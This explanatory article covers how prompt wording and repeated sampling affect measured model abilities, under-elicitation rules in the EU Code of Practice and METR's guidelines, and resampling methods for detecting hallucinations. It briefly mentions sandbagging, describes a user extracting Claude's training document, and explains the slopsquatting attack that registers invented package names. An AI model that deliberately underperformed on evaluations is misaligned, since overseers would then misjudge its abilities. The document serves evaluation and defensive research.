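| Benchmark | Right under every wording | Right under original wording | Right under at least one | Depends on wording |
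|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.5% | 2.9% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 18.5% | 49.3% | 76.6% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K | 77.8% | 93.8% | 97.8% | 19.7% |
| MATH500 | 68.9% | 84.0% | 93.4% | 23.6% |
| MMLU | 46.1% | 70.6% | 87.2% | 37.0% |
| BFCL | 58.2% | 74.2% | 84.1% | 23.5% |

The figures in the last column would rise if the researchers tried more wordings, since extra wordings can add questions to this group but not remove them. Some of the variation comes from nondeterminism, though, which changed the measured accessibility of 5.5% to 11.6% of GSM8K questions between identical runs, depending on the model.

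Lucky guesses also affect the multiple-choice results. A model that guessed at random would get a four-option question right under at least one of seven wordings 87% of the time, which matches the median for MMLU. Real models don't make a new random guess for each wording, but the MMLU figure is still weak evidence of hidden knowledge.

The evidence from GSM8K is stronger because its answers are numbers, which are hard to guess. Of the questions it missed in their original wording, the median model answered 64% correctly in at least one alternative wording and 28% correctly in most wordings. One wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model can't solve a problem.

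#### Models with nearly equal averages

The researchers found 118 pairs of models whose mean accessibility on a benchmark differed by at most two points. In 62 of these pairs (53%), one model had the higher Access@5 and the other the higher Reliable@5.

Some of this follows from arithmetic. For two wordings, the scores always satisfy:

`Access@2 + Reliable@2 = 2 × mean accessibility`

If two models have exactly the same mean, the one with the higher Access@2 must have the lower Reliable@2. Frequent reversals between models with nearly equal means are therefore unsurprising, and their size matters more than their frequency. The models differed by more than two points on both measures in only 11 of the 118 pairs, and eight of those 11 reversals were statistically significant on both measures.

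The largest difference was between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU. Their mean accessibility differed by at most 0.1 points, but Llama-3-8B scored 10.0 points higher on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points lower on Access@5.

A reversal can also affect how many calls a system makes. On BFCL, GPT-5.4 mini and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B had nearly the same mean accessibility. Qwen could solve more of the questions at least some of the time, but it needed an average of 1.92 attempts per question it could solve, compared with 1.50 for GPT-5.4 mini. A system that retries until it succeeds would make about 28% more calls with Qwen.

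#### What changes when reasoning is on

Faghih and colleagues also turned on reasoning mode in six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the average scores before and after.

| Benchmark | Original wording | Every wording | At least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 39.5% → 54.0% | 13.7% → 23.9% | 69.7% → 80.0% |
| GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 96.4% → 97.4% |
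| MATH500 | 84.4% → 93.7% | 65.7% → 77.2% | 92.9% → 97.6% |
| MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 86.3% → 89.5% |
| BFCL | 70.6% → 74.9% | 51.4% → 55.2% | 80.9% → 87.5% |

On GSM8K, reasoning raised the every-wording score by more than twice as much as it raised ordinary accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have understated the improvement.

On MMLU, accuracy fell by only 3.0 points, but the share of questions answered correctly under every wording fell by 10.9 points. Accessibility rose for 25% of the questions and fell for 32%. Qwen3-8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy but lost 4.4 points on the every-wording score. Reasoning may have made the models less consistent, but the program that extracted the MMLU answers may also have contributed by misreading long or unusually formatted replies.

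### Why a low score does not rule out an ability

An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone attack a computer network needs to know whether it can do so with at least one prompt an attacker might use. One verified success shows that it can, but a failure shows only that it didn't succeed with that prompt on that attempt.

Suppose a model succeeds at a task 2% of the time. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success. If the attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, the failures hardly matter. A run of 20 failures is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a success rate as high as 14%.

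Running more attempts with the same prompt narrows this range but doesn't show how the model would perform with a better prompt or set-up. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Further training can also change what a model does, so *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k does not predict performance after training or set an upper limit on it.

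#### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to looking for this best case. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, they agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation, where the evaluator fails to draw out an ability the model has. The elicitation must also minimise the risk of deception by the model, including sandbagging, where the model deliberately performs worse on a test.

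Evaluators must use elicitation at least as good as that of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with the same tools, so the best case depends on the threat. A score from a prompt that takes a team of specialists a month to develop is better evidence of what a well-funded attacker could do than of what a novice could do.

The Code also covers the resources evaluators need, including access to the model version with the fewest safety measures, enough computing power for repeated runs, and staff to find bugs or refusals that could lower the score. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. But these sections don't set a minimum number of prompts or attempts, so developers still have to judge when they have tried hard enough.

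Signing is voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the Act for these models since August 2026.

#### METR's guidelines

The example guidelines from METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, are more practical. They describe how to measure what a model could do after a moderate amount of further improvement. Evaluators first give the model good tools and basic training in using them, then sort its remaining failures into three groups.

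- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples include a bug that cuts off the instructions and a refusal that a little training would remove.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but checking less could cause mistakes elsewhere.

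If a spurious failure, such as a refusal, occurs in the final test, the evaluator may fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. This makes sense when the test is meant to measure what an attacker could do after removing the refusal, but it would be strange on an ordinary benchmark, where a refusal earns no marks.

The result depends on sorting the failures correctly. According to METR's *Autonomy evals guide*, treating a real failure as spurious would overestimate the model's ability, and overlooking an easy fix would underestimate it. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not tested whether its three groups behave as expected. It recommends that another team then try to improve the score, which would give direct evidence of how much the first team had missed.

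### A set-up that changes more than wording

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games that come without instructions. The model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists a November 2026 score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month.

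The two set-ups differ in what the model retains as it plays. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers an earlier version of the model, explains that in the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. A person who had to start each move from written notes would probably play worse too, even with the same instructions.

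The earlier GPT-6 Astra had an even larger gap. At the highest effort setting, it scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 98.6% on the adapted one, which was also about a third cheaper to run. The effect of one setting can depend heavily on another. Effort made a large difference on the standard set-up, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, but little on the adapted one, where they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%.

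OpenAI and ARC Prize had already disagreed about which set-up to use. OpenAI reported in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing old context raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that it used standard settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

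Both sides had a point because they were asking different questions. The standard score compares models through the same simple interface, while the adapted score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both. The adapted score is more relevant to a safety evaluator because an attacker can use those features too.

### Choosing the best prompt without inflating the score

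Searching for the best-scoring prompt can inflate the score through luck, so evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve prompts and tools on a development set and take the final score from a separate test set. METR treats a much higher score on the development set than on the test set as a possible sign that the improvements fit only the development tasks. The two sets must not share questions, even reworded ones, because the overlap could inflate the score again.

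This gives a fair score for the chosen prompt, but the search may have missed a better one. Automatic prompt search can also lower performance. When Faghih and colleagues tested two search methods, GEPA and MIPROv2, on five models, average accuracy rose from 49.0% to 56.7% on TruthfulQA but fell from 92.2% to 89.6% on GSM8K. An evaluator looking for the best case should therefore keep the original prompt among the candidates.

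Separate questions don't solve the problem for pass@k and Access@k, because a different attempt or wording may succeed on each question. These scores are good evidence of an ability only if a guess is unlikely to pass, as with a program that must pass thorough tests. METR suggests looking closely at tasks with very uneven results. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task, the high scores may come from lucky guesses, or the low ones from crashes or unclear instructions.

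## Asking again to test whether an answer was made up

Repeated sampling can also help detect made-up answers when nobody has an answer key. Suppose a model gives a date of birth for a little-known researcher. If a user asks again in a new session and gets a different date, at least one is wrong, and the model may well have made up both.

When a model has learned a fact well, it gives most of the probability to one answer, so repeated runs keep returning it. When it has learned only what kind of answer the question needs, such as a day and a month, it spreads the probability over many answers, and repeated runs differ. If models behave this way and the runs are independent, so that no run can copy an earlier answer, disagreement between runs is evidence that the model was guessing.

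Suppose half of a model's birthday answers are learned facts and half are guesses. If the model gives each learned date 95% of the time, two runs agree on it about 90% of the time. If it spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates, two guesses agree only 0.3% of the time. The chance that the model was guessing is therefore 91% when two runs disagree and 0.3% when they agree.

Now suppose that 60% of the model's guesses at any one person's birthday are the same date. If two answers differ, the chance that the model is guessing is still 87%, but if they match, the chance is about 29% instead of 0.3%. Matching answers are reassuring only if the model's guesses vary widely, and some fabrications appear every time the question is asked.

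### Facts that appear once in training

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of the first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

Answers can vary this much only if the question allows many different answers. When the researchers asked the same model how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", each of its ten independent answers was 2 or 3, although the correct answer is 1. On a yes/no question, two guesses agree at least half the time, so a few matching answers are very weak evidence of knowledge.

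Kalai and colleagues link fabrications to facts that appear only once in the training data. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help a model predict another. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but another person's may appear only in an obituary, and many people's never appear.

The researchers estimate the share of missing facts with a method that Alan Turing devised. If many of the items in a sample have appeared exactly once, there are probably many others that have not appeared yet, and the share seen once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model, which has only learned to predict text, should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the full result is:

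`error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ`

The singleton rate is the share of facts seen once, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures calibration error, the gap between the model's probabilities and how often it is right. With a singleton rate of 20% and 100 million examples, the two middle terms subtract about 2 points, so a perfectly calibrated model would have an error rate of at least 18%.

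Calibration also helps explain why the invented dates vary. A model that always gave the same wrong birthday would be assigning a high probability to a false statement, and pretraining penalises such overconfidence. But this argument applies only to base models. The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot can make it less calibrated, and doesn't necessarily make it answer "I don't know" when it should. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give that answer zero marks, the same as a wrong one, which rewards guessing.

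Further training can also make answers less varied. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each test question from the base and chatbot versions of Qwen3-14B. All ten answers had the same meaning on 1.0% of questions for the base version and 28.5% for the chatbot version. Some of those repeated answers were presumably correct, but resampling cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones.

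### Asking who wrote a cited work

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) used this kind of disagreement to find invented citations. They asked each of six models for five references on each of 200 computer science topics, and labelled a title as invented if a web search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of the GPT-4 labels and agreed with at least 99 of them. By this measure, 46.8% of GPT-4's 1,000 titles and 73.6% of GPT-3's were invented.

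To test a title, the researchers asked the same model who wrote it, in three independent sessions at temperature 1. They then had the model estimate the overlap between each pair of author lists, from 0 to 100%, and used the average as the title's score. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one reply listed Mark Braverman and three others, while another listed Ran Gelles, Ankur Moitra and Amit Sahai. The two lists share no names, so their overlap is 0.

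The researchers compared this with asking the model ten times whether the reference exists and counting the yes answers. They expected the question about authors to work better, for the same reason detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. Two witnesses who are making up a story can easily both say yes, but are less likely to invent the same details.

The scores are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values, which here give the probability that a randomly chosen invented title looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. A useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. On GPT-4, the author question scored 0.878 and the best version of the direct question scored 0.887. The author question did better on ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, and combining the two approaches worked best on every model.

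The test can give the wrong result for both real and invented titles. A model may have learned that a paper exists but not who wrote it, so a real title can produce three different author lists. If an invented title resembles that of a well-known book, the model may give the book's authors every time.

### Comparing a passage with other versions

A longer answer may contain dozens of claims, some learned and some invented. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) developed a way to check each sentence separately. Agrawal and colleagues built on this method, among others.

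The researchers first generated a main passage at temperature zero, then sent the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1. In the most accurate version, a second model checks whether each of the 20 new passages supports each sentence of the main one. For a given sentence, a passage that supports it counts as 0 and one that doesn't counts as 1, and the average is the sentence's score. If only four of the 20 passages support a claim that someone studied in Vienna, for example, the sentence scores 0.8 and is probably invented.

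Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 biographical passages by GPT-3. People had already checked all 1,908 sentences and found only 27.0% fully accurate. Instead of AUROC, the researchers used the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores the same as the share of sentences being looked for. The method scored 93.4% for finding inaccurate sentences, but random guessing would have scored 73.0% because most sentences were inaccurate. Its score of 67.1% for finding accurate sentences is a clearer sign that it worked, since random guessing would have scored 27.0% and the average probability of the sentence's tokens scored 54.0%.

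The method's average score for a passage correlated at 0.78 with the human ratings. When the researchers compared GPT-3's sentences with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article instead of with the other samples, the correlation rose to 0.86. If a reliable source is available, checking it is better than asking the model again.

### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are different strings, but the differences don't indicate uncertainty about the capital of France. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues therefore measured how widely answers differ in meaning (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, *Nature*, 2024).

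They first sampled ten answers to a question at temperature 1. A language model then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers together only if each implied the other in the context of the question. The last step was to calculate the entropy of the groups. The simplest version of the formula needs only the share of answers in each group, p_c:

`semantic entropy = −sum_c p_c × ln(p_c)`

Suppose nine of ten answers give the same date and one gives another. The shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303 = 0.33 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). If the answers instead fall into groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the entropy is 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 1.28 nats. The table compares these with other cases.

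| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.69 |
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 1.28 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, life sciences and arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790. An entropy measure that treated different phrasings as different answers scored 0.691. When the researchers showed the models their own sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true, the AUROC was 0.698.

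High semantic entropy shows that a model is guessing, but the guess may still be right. A model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Low entropy doesn't show that an answer is true either, because a model can consistently repeat an error it learned from its training data. Farquhar and colleagues say their method doesn't cover such errors.

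The researchers needed an extra step for biographies, because a second version might discuss someone's family where the first discussed their career. They split biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people into 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and generated three new answers to each question. They then calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The entropy predicted false claims better than asking the model directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

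### Results in 2026

Newer comparisons are less favourable to these methods. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on the same replies from recent open-weight models, using five samples per question at temperature 1. They did not include Agrawal and colleagues' method. The table shows the AUROC of four detectors, averaged over the question-answering data sets.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
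|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.737 | 0.698 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Token probabilities | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Trained probe | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

The SelfCheckGPT row is for a version that uses a small model to detect contradictions. The third detector scores a single reply by how probable its tokens were, and it beat both resampling methods on all four models. The trained probe, SAPLMA, is a classifier that takes the model's hidden states as input. It did best, but it requires access to those states and examples labelled as right or wrong.

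Li and colleagues found that on Qwen3-14B, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one only 59% of the time, compared with the 79% that Farquhar and colleagues reported. They did not isolate the cause, but they used half as many samples, and their questions included multiple-choice items and common misconceptions, which a model may repeat consistently. Newer chatbots may also give less varied answers, as in Liu's experiment.

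The results also depended on the task. On mathematics problems with Llama-3.1-8B, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.810, while semantic entropy scored 0.509, barely better than chance. This is possibly because two long solutions can reach the same number without implying each other, so semantic entropy would put them in separate groups.

Other studies from 2026 also found that resampling did worse than the alternatives. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in five languages and found that a classifier trained on the models' internal signals outperformed both SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy. The study used a version of SelfCheckGPT that compares words, which is simpler than the best version. *BEACON* (2026) introduces a competing detector, whose best run scored 0.825, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy and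 0.579 for approximations of SelfCheckGPT. Researchers who propose a new method have less reason to tune its rivals, so the size of that gap is weak evidence of how much better the new detector is.

A detector can score well overall and still do poorly on fabrications. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*) re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or reducing errors, and separated replies that admit uncertainty from confident errors. The detectors flagged the admissions more often than the confident errors. A user doesn't need a detector to notice "I'm not sure", so a test set with many such replies can make a detector look more useful than it is.

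Resampling still has a practical advantage, since anyone who can query a commercial model can use it. Users usually can't see the model's hidden states, and some services don't provide token probabilities.

### Choosing how to repeat the question

Each repeat should start in a fresh session, with any memory of past conversations turned off. A model that can see its earlier answer may copy it, and the match would then not be evidence. Asking "Are you sure?" in the same conversation is a different test, because it also suggests that the first answer was wrong.

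The temperature should usually be close to 1, because matching answers at a low temperature are poor evidence that a model knows something. Suppose a model is guessing a date and, at temperature 1, gives one date a probability of 0.4 and three others 0.2 each, treating each date as a single token. Ten runs would all return the first date only about once in 10,000 tests. At temperature 0.2, the softmax formula raises that date's probability to 0.91, and ten runs would all return it 41% of the time. At temperature zero, the model would return it nearly every time, with occasional exceptions due to rounding.

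A temperature of 1 can also make a weak model vary its answers to questions it often gets right, as Llama-3-8B did in tests by Pinhanez and colleagues. Repeatedly asking the model about a few facts it should know gives a baseline. If those answers also vary, disagreement on the doubtful question is much weaker evidence that the answer was made up.

#### How many repeats

A few repeats are enough to expose a guess when the model's answers vary widely. In the example with four dates, three runs at temperature 1 would all agree only 9% of the time. But if the model gave its most common date 80% of the time, three runs would all agree about half the time. For long passages, Manakul and colleagues found that extra samples brought diminishing returns. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation with human ratings only from 0.783 to 0.765.

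Showing that an answer is stable takes more runs. Let r be the recurrence probability, the chance that a fresh run returns the same answer. The chance of n identical answers in n independent runs is then rⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the lower limit for r at 95% confidence:

`lower limit = 0.05^(1/n)`

| Identical answers in a row | Lower limit for the recurrence probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.37 |
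| 5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.86 |
| 59 | 0.95 |

Ten identical answers in ten tries therefore show only that the probability of getting that answer again is above about 0.74, so the model might still give a different answer a quarter of the time. This limit applies only to the prompt, settings and model version tested, and it does not measure how likely the answer is to be true.

#### What counts as the same answer

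Exact matching works well for package names, case numbers and dates in a fixed format, where a single changed character matters, but badly for sentences. Kim and colleagues found that when they changed the decoding settings, Llama models gave identical replies only 34% of the time but assigned the error to the same category 85% of the time. Even lists of names can be hard to compare. Agrawal and colleagues found simple text matching inaccurate for this, so they used a language model instead.

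Grouping answers by meaning requires deciding which differences matter. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Their method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a guess. The two answers agree if a reader needs only the year, but "1998" neither confirms nor contradicts the exact day.

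#### Same or different wording

Faghih and colleagues found that rewording a question changes the answer more often than repeating it does, so rewording should expose some errors that repetition misses. A sensible order is to repeat the original wording first and then try several others, keeping the two sets of results separate.

Kim and colleagues wrote 30 paraphrases of each question to find out whether models could correct their own errors. About ten paraphrases were enough to classify most errors the same way as all 30. When a Gemma model could answer a missed question correctly, it typically did so for only 17% of the paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 17% chance, asking three would produce at least one correct answer 43% of the time, and asking ten would do so 84% of the time. The researchers had an answer key, but a user without one would see only that the answers differed,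 and the correct answer might be in the minority.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for wrong answers that change from run to run, while Kim and colleagues use it for wrong answers that persist through every rewording of the question.

### The Claude Opus 4.5 "soul document"

In November 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to produce a long document about the character and values that Anthropic wanted it to have. Models often invent text when users ask for their hidden instructions, so the document could have been made up. Weiss regenerated the response ten times and found only one difference, a missing parenthetical remark (quoted in Willison 2025, *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*). Gizmodo's *Anthropic Accidentally Gives the World a Peek Into Its Model’s ‘Soul’* slightly overstates the match by describing the ten versions as exactly the same. It also reports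 that other users obtained identical snippets.

Ten matching copies of a long text are much stronger evidence than ten matching dates, because every token is another chance for the copies to diverge. If a model had a 99% chance of repeating each token in a 1,000-token passage, it would reproduce the whole passage about once in 23,000 attempts. A low temperature would make repetition more likely, but probably not enough to explain the match, because long replies diverged even at temperature zero in the Thinking Machines experiment.

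The regenerations therefore suggested that Claude had stored a text during training and was unlikely to be composing a new one each time. They could not show where that text came from or whether Anthropic had written it. In an online discussion, Weiss said he could not rule out a "consistent hallucination" but thought it unlikely.

Confirmation came from outside the model, when Amanda Askell of Anthropic said that the text was based on a real document that the company had used to train Claude. Anthropic published the full document as Claude's constitution in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). Askell also said that the versions users had extracted were mostly faithful but not always completely accurate, so a passage that came back the same every time could still have contained mistakes.

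## Fabrications that repeat

Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced its soul document almost unchanged ten times because it had learned a real text. Models repeat some invented details just as reliably, so repeatability (how often the same query returns the same output) doesn't show whether an answer is true.

### Invented software packages

Programmers often build on packages, ready-made bundles of code installed from public repositories such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. These fabrications are easy to study because a program can look up each name. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked the 2.23 million package names the models recommended. Of these, 19.7% did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2% and open ones 21.7%.

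The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The table shows how often the same invented name appeared again.

| Times the name returned | Share of invented names |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 to 9 | 15% |
| 10 | 43% |

On average, a name came back in roughly half of the runs. If every name had a 50% chance of returning in each run, only about one in 1,000 would have come back all ten times, and about as many would never have come back. The two peaks therefore show that some invented names are one-off guesses, while others are answers the model gives consistently to a particular prompt.

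Repeating a prompt exposes only some of the invented names. Sending it once more would expose about half, and sending it ten times would expose 57% but make the other 43% look reliable. Most of the benefit comes from the first repeat, because most names that return once return every time.

The 43% describes the invented names that users are likely to see, not all the names a model could invent. A name that appears in every run is far more likely to be sampled than one that appears in one run out of 50.

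Less random decoding would not remove the repeatable names. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted four models to their more probable tokens, the models invented names slightly more often. They infer that greedy decoding would still produce invented names, because the most probable name can be a fabrication. Typing errors don't explain most of them either, since 48.6% of the invented Python names differed from the nearest real name by at least six single-character edits. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. A model that has learned a real name but associates it with the wrong language could easily repeat it.

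Asking a different question can help identify fabrications. When asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested classified more than 75% of names correctly. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. The test did not separate fabrications by how often they recurred, so it doesn't show how well the question works on those that recurred every time.

#### Why repeatable names create a security risk

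In an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting, an attacker queries popular models, notes the package names they invent, and registers a malicious package under one of them. Anyone whose assistant later recommends that name may install the attacker's code. A name that a model gives to everyone who asks a common question could reach many people, so it is much more useful to an attacker than one that appears in one run out of 1,000. Kovacs (2026), in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, reports that researchers have demonstrated a version of the attack against popular AI assistants.

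The attack also defeats the obvious check, which is to search the repository for the package. That search shows that the package doesn't exist only until the attacker registers the name.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the main experiment with the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The November 2026 version of the paper checks names against the live repositories and counts a name as invented if its package did not exist when the model produced it. Between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of package mentions were invented, close to the rate for commercial models in the original study. The rate for the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, was 4.80%, far below the original study's average for open models. Previous versions of the paper gave rates about a quarter higher, and the largest single reason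 was that they counted some correct import statements as invented packages.

Churilov drew only one answer per prompt, so the replication measures how often newer models invent names but not how often they repeat the same name. The 43% figure still comes from older models, and the rate for newer models could be higher or lower.

Only 25 of the 2,282 distinct names that the five models invented became real packages within about six months. At least one contained malware, and others may have come from researchers or people reserving a name. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malware packages before the repositories removed them.

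### Errors that a model gives every time

The same problem affects ordinary factual questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model gives every time. In the experiments, the model answered each question once with greedy decoding and 15 times at temperature 0.5. An error counted as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and all 16 answers had the same meaning.

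They then tested how well several detectors could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. The table shows AUROC values for Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, where 0.5 is chance.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Trained probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
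| Trained probe with a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting ordinary errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. It scored below 0.5 on self-consistent errors in six of the eight combinations of four models and two question sets.

A score slightly below chance follows almost directly from the definition. If every sampled answer has the same meaning, the entropy is zero. Some correct answers vary, so they get a higher entropy and look more suspicious than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't compare repeated answers, but they also did worse on self-consistent errors. These errors also resemble correct answers in the model's probabilities and hidden states.

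The temperature of 0.5 probably made the errors look more stable than they would at temperature 1. In a separate test, Li, Dai and Li (2026) found in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in all ten runs for about 12% of its errors on a reading-comprehension benchmark. Training the model to vary its answers more raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on that benchmark from 0.705 to at most 0.759. The gain is modest, and the method requires retraining the model.

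Repeated sampling may expose a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If a larger model reduced varying errors from 20% of answers to 8%, while self-consistent errors stayed at 5%, it would be more accurate, but the share of its errors that repetition can't expose would rise from 20% to 38%.

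### Agreement between different models

The last row of the table shows that a second model can help. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to another model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, because different models rarely seemed to share self-consistent errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made such an error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time.

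Even that much overlap makes agreement weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were unrelated. Suppose the first model gets 10% of questions wrong, and the second matches 85% of its correct answers. If the second also repeats 10% of the first model's errors, 1.3% of their matching answers are wrong. If it repeated only 1% of them, as it might if the errors were unrelated, 0.13% would be wrong. Agreement is useful in both cases, but assuming independence in the first case would understate the error rate among matching answers tenfold.

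Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, changing each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options or translating it. Highly consistent answers were wrong less often than the others (5.8% compared with 33.7%), but they made up about nine in ten answers and so still contained 60% of all the errors. In 77.7% of these consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version of the question.

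The two models also tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, both should have been wrong on about 45 of the 4,264 test items they had in common. Both were wrong on 282, and consistently so on 159 of those. Difficult questions would cause some of this overlap even if the models shared no training data. Whatever the cause, an evaluator can't treat a second model's answers as an independent check on the first's.

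Agreement between models on a package name can be misleading. Churilov found 104 names that all five models had invented. These names made up less than 5% of the distinct invented names, but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. Spracklen and colleagues had found that 81% of invented names came from only one model each, but that figure counts every name once, so rare inventions have the same weight as names that models recommend hundreds of times.

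Churilov suggests that models might share an invented name because tutorials in their training data refer to a package by an informal name instead of the one needed to install it, or because the models overextend a naming convention. More than half of the 104 names were a single edit away from a registered package. If either explanation is right, asking more models would produce more matching answers but no new evidence that the package exists.

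### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A model can repeat an error even when it is able to give the correct answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia and general-knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in one greedy run and five sampled ones, then added a short preface before each question. In one preface, a child asked for help with a school project. The other described two students, Alice and Bob, preparing for a test, and contained a few spelling mistakes.

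Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways, including token probability and semantic entropy, and set the threshold that best separated correct answers from errors. The model's certainty was above this threshold for between 10% and 40% of the errors. No threshold would separate the two groups perfectly, so that range alone is not strong evidence of a special kind of error.

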